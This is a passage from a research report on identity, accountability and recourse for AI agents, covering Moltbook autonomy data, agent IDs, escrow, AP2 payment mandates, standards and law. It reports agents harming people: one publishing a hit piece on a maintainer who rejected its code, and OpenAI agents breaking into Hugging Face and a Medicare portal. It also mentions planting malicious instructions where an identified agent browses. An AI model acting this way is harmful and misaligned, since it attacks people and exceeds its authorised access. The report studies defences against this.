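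Li's main check on this method used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits Li's interpretation, but attentive owners would have reconnected their agents first whether or not they dictated the posts. Irregular timing can also have other causes, such as technical faults.

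An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may still be following its owner's wishes. *When Agents Talk* explains that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, style and rules for posting. An owner could tell an agent to promote a cryptocurrency every four hours, and Li's method would class the agent as autonomous. The percentages are therefore better read as estimates of how often humans stepped in than of how many agents chose their own aims.

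There was also little sustained interaction to study. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days. Of those who posted, 91.4% never returned to their own threads, and in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocated, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

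Voting worked no better as a source of reputation. Because 97.3% of comments received no upvotes and only 1,084 received a downvote, an agent could learn almost nothing from votes about whom to trust. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found more evidence of social pressure in what agents wrote. Agents objected when others broke a community's norms, and hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies, although agents usually withdrew from quarrels rather than escalating them. But an objection in one thread is much less useful than a rating, because a stranger deciding whether to deal with the offending agent is unlikely to find it.

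Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute much of this behaviour to Moltbook's instructions, which agents fetch and follow every 30 minutes by default. Limits on posting took effect at once, but agents ignored advice to upvote good posts until the platform made upvoting an explicit step in their checklist. In experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues, agents also checked claims reliably only when the procedure required it. A marketplace that wants agents to rate sellers may have to make rating a step in every purchase.

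These results may not apply to trade. A Moltbook agent loses nothing by abandoning a conversation, while a shopping agent has to keep talking until it has bought what it was sent to buy. The identity problems are more likely to apply, because dishonest sellers would have even more to gain from posing as many different parties.

### When nobody can find the operator

Accounts from September 2026 of personal agents asking one another for private data are anecdotal and don't establish what the owners had told their agents to do. The incidents below are better documented, but in each one an agent harmed a person or an organisation, rather than dealing with another agent. They are still useful evidence about recourse, since a harmed party has to find whoever runs the agent, and the operator has to know what the agent did.

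In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. Willison (2026) recounts the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which has the same title as Shambaugh's original post about it. In a follow-up, Shambaugh wrote that the agent was still active and that nobody had claimed it. About a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side.

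Shambaugh could see the agent's account and its blog but could not trace either to a person. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator eventually came forward voluntarily and anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The agent had rotated between several AI models.

Shambaugh thought a human might have ordered the attack, but argued that this hardly changed the danger, because one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. Whether someone ordered it could matter a great deal for recourse, since it is easier to hold a person responsible for an attack they ordered than for one they failed to prevent, but in either case he would first have to identify that person.

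Even a well-known operator may not know what its agent is doing. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI had been alerted, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. It sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

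## Proposed identity and accountability mechanisms

Shambaugh could not find the person behind the agent that attacked him, and no improvement to his own software would have changed that. Most research on safe agents changes the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is not enough, because a well-trained agent still has to deal with agents that other companies trained differently or badly. The paper compares this to road safety, where driver training helps but roads also need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras.

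In the talk *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, Chan adds that competition may lead companies to release agents before they are safe. An agent can scam people only by interacting with them, so it can do little harm if websites and other agents refuse to deal with it. Chan suggests that websites could use anti-bot software to block agents without a valid ID, but calls enforcement an open question.

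Chan and colleagues sort their proposals into three functions. Attribution connects actions and other information to particular agents or people through identity binding, certification and agent IDs. Interaction covers commitment devices, agent channels, oversight layers and communication protocols. Agent channels separate agents' traffic from other traffic, so that a service can shut agents out during an attack. Oversight layers flag risky actions so that a person or another system can stop them. Communication protocols, such as A2A, give agents common rules for exchanging messages. Response deals with harm after it occurs, through incident reporting, which collects people's and agents' accounts of what went wrong, and rollbacks, which undo what an agent did.

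### Identity binding

Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal person, such as a human or a company. This requires verifying that person's identity and then connecting it to the agent, much as a registry connects a car's number plate to its owner.

In the $85 monitor purchase, binding would let the studio find the firm and demand a refund. If the marketplace counted people rather than accounts, binding would also make it harder for a cheat to return under a new name or for a seller to invent 47 satisfied buyers. It would not help with an honest misunderstanding over shipping, and a seller may still refuse to refund the studio after being identified.

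The main objection is the loss of privacy. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and deter whistleblowers. They answer that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity bound to an agent and reveal it only to authorised parties, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

Flanagan (2026) warns in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that services that never learn a user's name could still use an agent's identifier to link that user's activities. An agent's requests can also reveal more than browsing does. For example, a request for a flight might reveal that the user has a medical condition and is travelling to a job interview that they want to hide from their employer.

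Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 specialists. An agent would register with a third party and receive a pseudonymous identifier. A counterparty could ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as the agent's permissions. The registry would disclose more sensitive data through a legal process if the agent caused harm.

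The workshop's identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that each counterparty sees a different one. This would keep shops from sharing information about a customer, but also customers from sharing information about a shop. Reputation requires a lasting identifier, so sellers probably need less privacy than buyers, or the registry would have to keep sellers' records.

### Certification

Certification means making, checking and revoking claims about an agent's properties or behaviour. A certificate might state which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, or how it handles confidential data. A certifier could also confirm that the refurbishing firm's agent reserves a monitor after promising it to a buyer. This would address the double sales seen in BazaarBench, but it would not ensure that the firm's staff send the monitor.

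As with agent cards, a valid signature does not make a certificate's claims true, and certifiers sometimes fail to check them. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which sold a privacy seal to websites but often skipped the checks it advertised. Edelman found in 2009 that websites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

The monitor example shows how this can happen. Suppose anyone can buy a seal without a real check, and the seal brings in one extra sale. A cheat would pay up to $85 for the seal, while an honest firm would pay at most $15, its profit on the sale. A seal therefore helps buyers only if cheats find it much harder to get than honest firms do. Chan and colleagues suggest supervising certifiers and making them disclose their methods. They also note that buyers can sometimes skip certification and check the product itself, for instance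 by testing code an agent has written. A buyer who pays for a monitor before delivery cannot do this.

### Agent IDs

An agent ID identifies one running copy of an agent and can carry information such as certificates and a link to a legal person. If a firm's sales agent cheated ten buyers on different platforms, an ID could show that all ten had dealt with the same agent. It could also connect the agent to any helper agents it created. Existing login tokens usually work with only one service, so they cannot do this.

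An ID is much less useful for predicting what the agent will do next. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, and that anyone with a copy of the model can run many instances at once. They argue that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to hardware. Hadfield and colleagues add that developers can split agents into different versions or merge them, so an ID system would also have to track which earlier agents each one came from.

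*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's ID include a fingerprint of its model, a record of its past performance, and the identity of the person who delegated authority to it. A marked change in behaviour could then expose an operator who had secretly swapped the model. This check would not reveal that a firm had stopped shipping goods if its sales agent still negotiated as before.

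Copying agents is a much bigger problem for predicting conduct than for recourse. A refurbishing firm that replaces its agent every hour still owes the studio $85. For a purchase like this one, reliably linking the agent to the seller matters more than giving each copy of the software a unique number.

IDs also create a new risk. An attacker who can recognise a particular agent and knows which websites it uses could plant malicious instructions there.

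### Commitment devices

A commitment device makes a promise enforceable. The simplest one for the monitor purchase is escrow, in which a third party holds the $85 and releases it only when the monitor arrives. A seller who never ships then gains nothing, and the studio no longer needs to be 85% sure of delivery before ordering. Apart from fees and delay, any reasonable chance of delivery would justify the order.

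The third party still has to find out whether the monitor arrived. Smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that move money when set conditions are met, can enforce a promise without a human. But Chan and colleagues note that they don't help when the condition depends on the physical world and no reliable source reports it. An AI escrow agent doesn't solve this problem, since the one Shekkizhar and colleagues tested accepted the seller's false claim.

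An agent that misunderstands its principal could lock money into an unwanted purchase, and two sellers' agents could use an enforceable agreement to keep prices high.

### Rollbacks

Rollbacks void or reverse an agent's actions. If the shopping agent ordered the wrong monitor because it misread "accepted", a rollback could cancel the order and return the money. A rollback works less well once the firm has spent money on shipping, and it cannot reverse some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot.

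Merchants may resist rollbacks because unpredictable cancellations make planning harder. Chan and colleagues also warn of moral hazard, because people who can easily undo mistakes have less reason to prevent them. They suggest making users pay a premium or bear part of each loss, as insurers do.

Chan and colleagues note that rollbacks and oversight layers help even if few others adopt them. An agent ID, by contrast, is useful only if others recognise it, and a communication protocol only if the other party also uses it. This advantage of rollbacks is clearest for actions inside a company's own systems, such as deleting files. To reverse a payment, the studio needs help from the seller, a bank or a card network.

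### Authorising and tracing one purchase

Agents often impersonate their users, for example by clicking through a website while logged in as them, so the website cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that agents instead present a digital token that names both the user and the agent.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third, signed by the user, authorizes the agent to do certain tasks until a set time. South and colleagues consider plain-language permissions too ambiguous to rely on alone, since people can disagree about what counts as a "private email". They suggest that a model translate the user's wishes into precise rules, which the user then approves. However, users who receive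 too many approval requests may stop reading them.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar idea to purchases. It relies on mandates, which are signed permissions to buy something or pay for it. Suppose the studio owner will pay up to $90 for a monitor and does not want to approve the final order. Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would work like this:

1. The shopping agent drafts two "open" mandates. One lists acceptable items and sellers, and the other sets a price range and a payment card.
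2. The owner approves both on a trusted surface, a screen that must run on ordinary code and not a language model, using a fingerprint or similar check. The trusted surface signs the mandates, which include the shopping agent's public key so that other agents cannot use them.
3. The shopping agent puts together an order with the firm, and the firm signs a checkout that states the item and the $85 price.
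4. The shopping agent signs two "closed" mandates for this exact order. Each contains a hash, a short code computed from the firm's signed checkout. If anyone later changes the price or the item, the hash no longer matches.
5. The credential provider, which manages the owner's payment card, checks the payment against the owner's limits and issues a payment token.
6. The firm checks the order against its own checkout and the owner's limits, and requests payment. Its payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to the same checkout.
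7. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and the firm signs one for the order.

If the owner later disputes the charge, an investigator can trace it back to the owner's approval. The hash in the payment mandate leads to the checkout that the firm signed. The shopping agent's signature leads to the open mandates, which lead to the owner's approval. In one version of AP2, the company that provides the agent signs on the owner's behalf, so the last step depends on that company having recorded the owner's consent correctly.

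These records would stop the shopping agent from spending $850 and the firm from changing the price unnoticed. They could also prevent some misunderstandings. The sample checkout in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a total price, a shipping policy and a return policy, so a similar checkout could show whether $85 includes shipping.

AP2 would offer less protection against a dishonest seller. The receipts prove that the firm accepted the order and that the payment succeeded, but not that a monitor arrived. A firm could also sign two checkouts for the same monitor. The owner could allow only sellers they already trust, but then the agent could not buy from honest sellers the owner doesn't know. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how to verify the records in a dispute, but not how to store or retrieve them, or how to resolve the dispute.

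The documentation itself could lead developers to use different units. It defines the price limit as a whole number of cents, but one example sets the maximum at 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who followed that example would write the owner's $90 limit as 90.00, which a strict checker might reject or read as 90 cents.

### What is standardised

AP2 is still a draft. Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for authentication standards that announced its work on agents in April 2026. Mastercard contributed a scheme called Verifiable Intent. The alliance's payments group will evaluate both and use them as a foundation for new specifications, according to *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*.

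The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agent identity at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan describes sessions on OAuth, a widely used system for giving one service limited access to a user's account on another, and on WIMSE, which covers the identities of running programs. Another session, AUDIT, covered tracing what agents do with delegated authority. OAuth and WIMSE participants discussed a basic ambiguity in OAuth, whose identifiers do not always distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. Flanagan reports open questions rather than a finished standard for agents.

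The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper with five focus areas but no implementation guidance. They also list an AI Agent Standards Initiative that NIST's AI centre launched in February.

Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and other documents and rated only WIMSE and the related SPIFFE system as ready for use. These identify a running program but do not establish what it may do. OAuth handles one step of delegation well but not a chain of them, as when the shopping agent asks another agent to book a courier. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes several proposals for such chains. In some, each handover can only narrow the permission, so the second agent could never spend more than the shopping agent allowed.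 Another allows one link in the chain to be revoked without cutting off an agent that someone else has also authorised.

Early choices can be hard to reverse. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between networks but does not verify their claims about which routes they offer. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a version that verifies these claims.

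### Recourse in law

Some existing law recognises contracts made by electronic agents, so Anthropic's remark that legal frameworks for agents' dealings do not yet exist is too strong where contracts are concerned. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, recognises contracts formed between two parties' electronic agents, even without human review. The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) also recognises such contracts and, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but it gives legislators a starting point.

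If the refurbishing firm takes $85 and ships nothing, it has probably broken an ordinary contract, whether or not software negotiated it. But the studio would have to find the firm, and a lawsuit would cost far more than $85. Credit card rules are more useful. Chan and colleagues point to US federal legislation that lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges, although a design studio might not count as a consumer.

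Anthropic's remark is more accurate when an agent does something its principal never wanted. The US act has a rule for people who make mistakes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but that rule does not clearly cover mistakes by a person's own agent. The UN model law limits a party's right to rely on an automated action that it knew, or should have known, the other side did not expect. Neither specifies how a principal and a developer should share the loss. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, identity binding does not fill this gap, because knowing who was involved does not determine who should pay.

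Some legislators want to make agents legal persons that can be sued. Hadfield and colleagues mention a bill before Argentina's Congress and a similar proposal in Delaware. They doubt that accountability requires legal personhood, since existing law can hold people and companies responsible for what their agents do. Personhood could even make compensation harder to get if a firm shifted its liability onto an agent with no money.

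### Who should build it

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private companies to build most of this infrastructure. Chan argues that people will prefer agents they can control, so developers have good reason to offer spending limits, monitoring and undo functions. Developers also benefit when their agents can interact with other agents, so they have a reason to support shared protocols and reputation systems. Google developed both A2A and AP2, which fits this prediction.

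Chan thinks only one gap clearly requires government action. If agents are to present official IDs, governments must provide a way to check that the IDs are genuine. For most other problems, Chan recommends monitoring first, because companies might neglect security, favour their own agents or lock users into incompatible systems. The case for government involvement is stronger for risks that no single customer pays to avoid, such as one attack that hijacks many companies' agents at once. US regulators addressed a similar risk in finance by standardising trading halts, but only after the 1987 stock market crash.

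Chan's argument is most convincing for tools that benefit the customer who pays for the agent. Refunds and dispute systems also impose costs on sellers, who may prefer to do without them. AP2 covers authorisation in detail but leaves dispute resolution to others, which roughly fits these incentives. Chan makes the related point that regulation made it easier for credit card customers to dispute charges. Governments can also fund research without running the systems. For example, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a programme on secure coordination between agents, which its director discusses in Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026).

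### Evidence that the mechanisms work

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (November 2025) judged that it was too early to tell whether identity and accountability schemes for agents would be effective or practical at scale. The proposals above give little reason to revise that judgement. Chan and colleagues argue mainly from analogies, such as number plates and encrypted websites, and Hadfield and colleagues present a design without a trial. The groups also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Chan co-wrote the proposal by South and colleagues, and Hadfield co-wrote *Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

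Some experiments have tested narrower checks. In BazaarBench, researchers recalculated old trades on the assumption that inspections always worked, and exploitation was no longer clearly profitable. Albayaydh and Zhao built a checker that compares each message with the rules of a negotiation before the other agent receives it. The checker made outcomes more consistent for both models they tested. A third task, in which three agents had to divide goods fairly, produced usable results in only 4.2% of runs. The checker examines only whether messages follow the rules, so a seller could pass it and still not ship the goods.

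Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations have taken the preliminary step of giving agents their own identities, while 45.6% run agents on shared access keys. When agents share a key, a record of its use cannot show which of them made a purchase.
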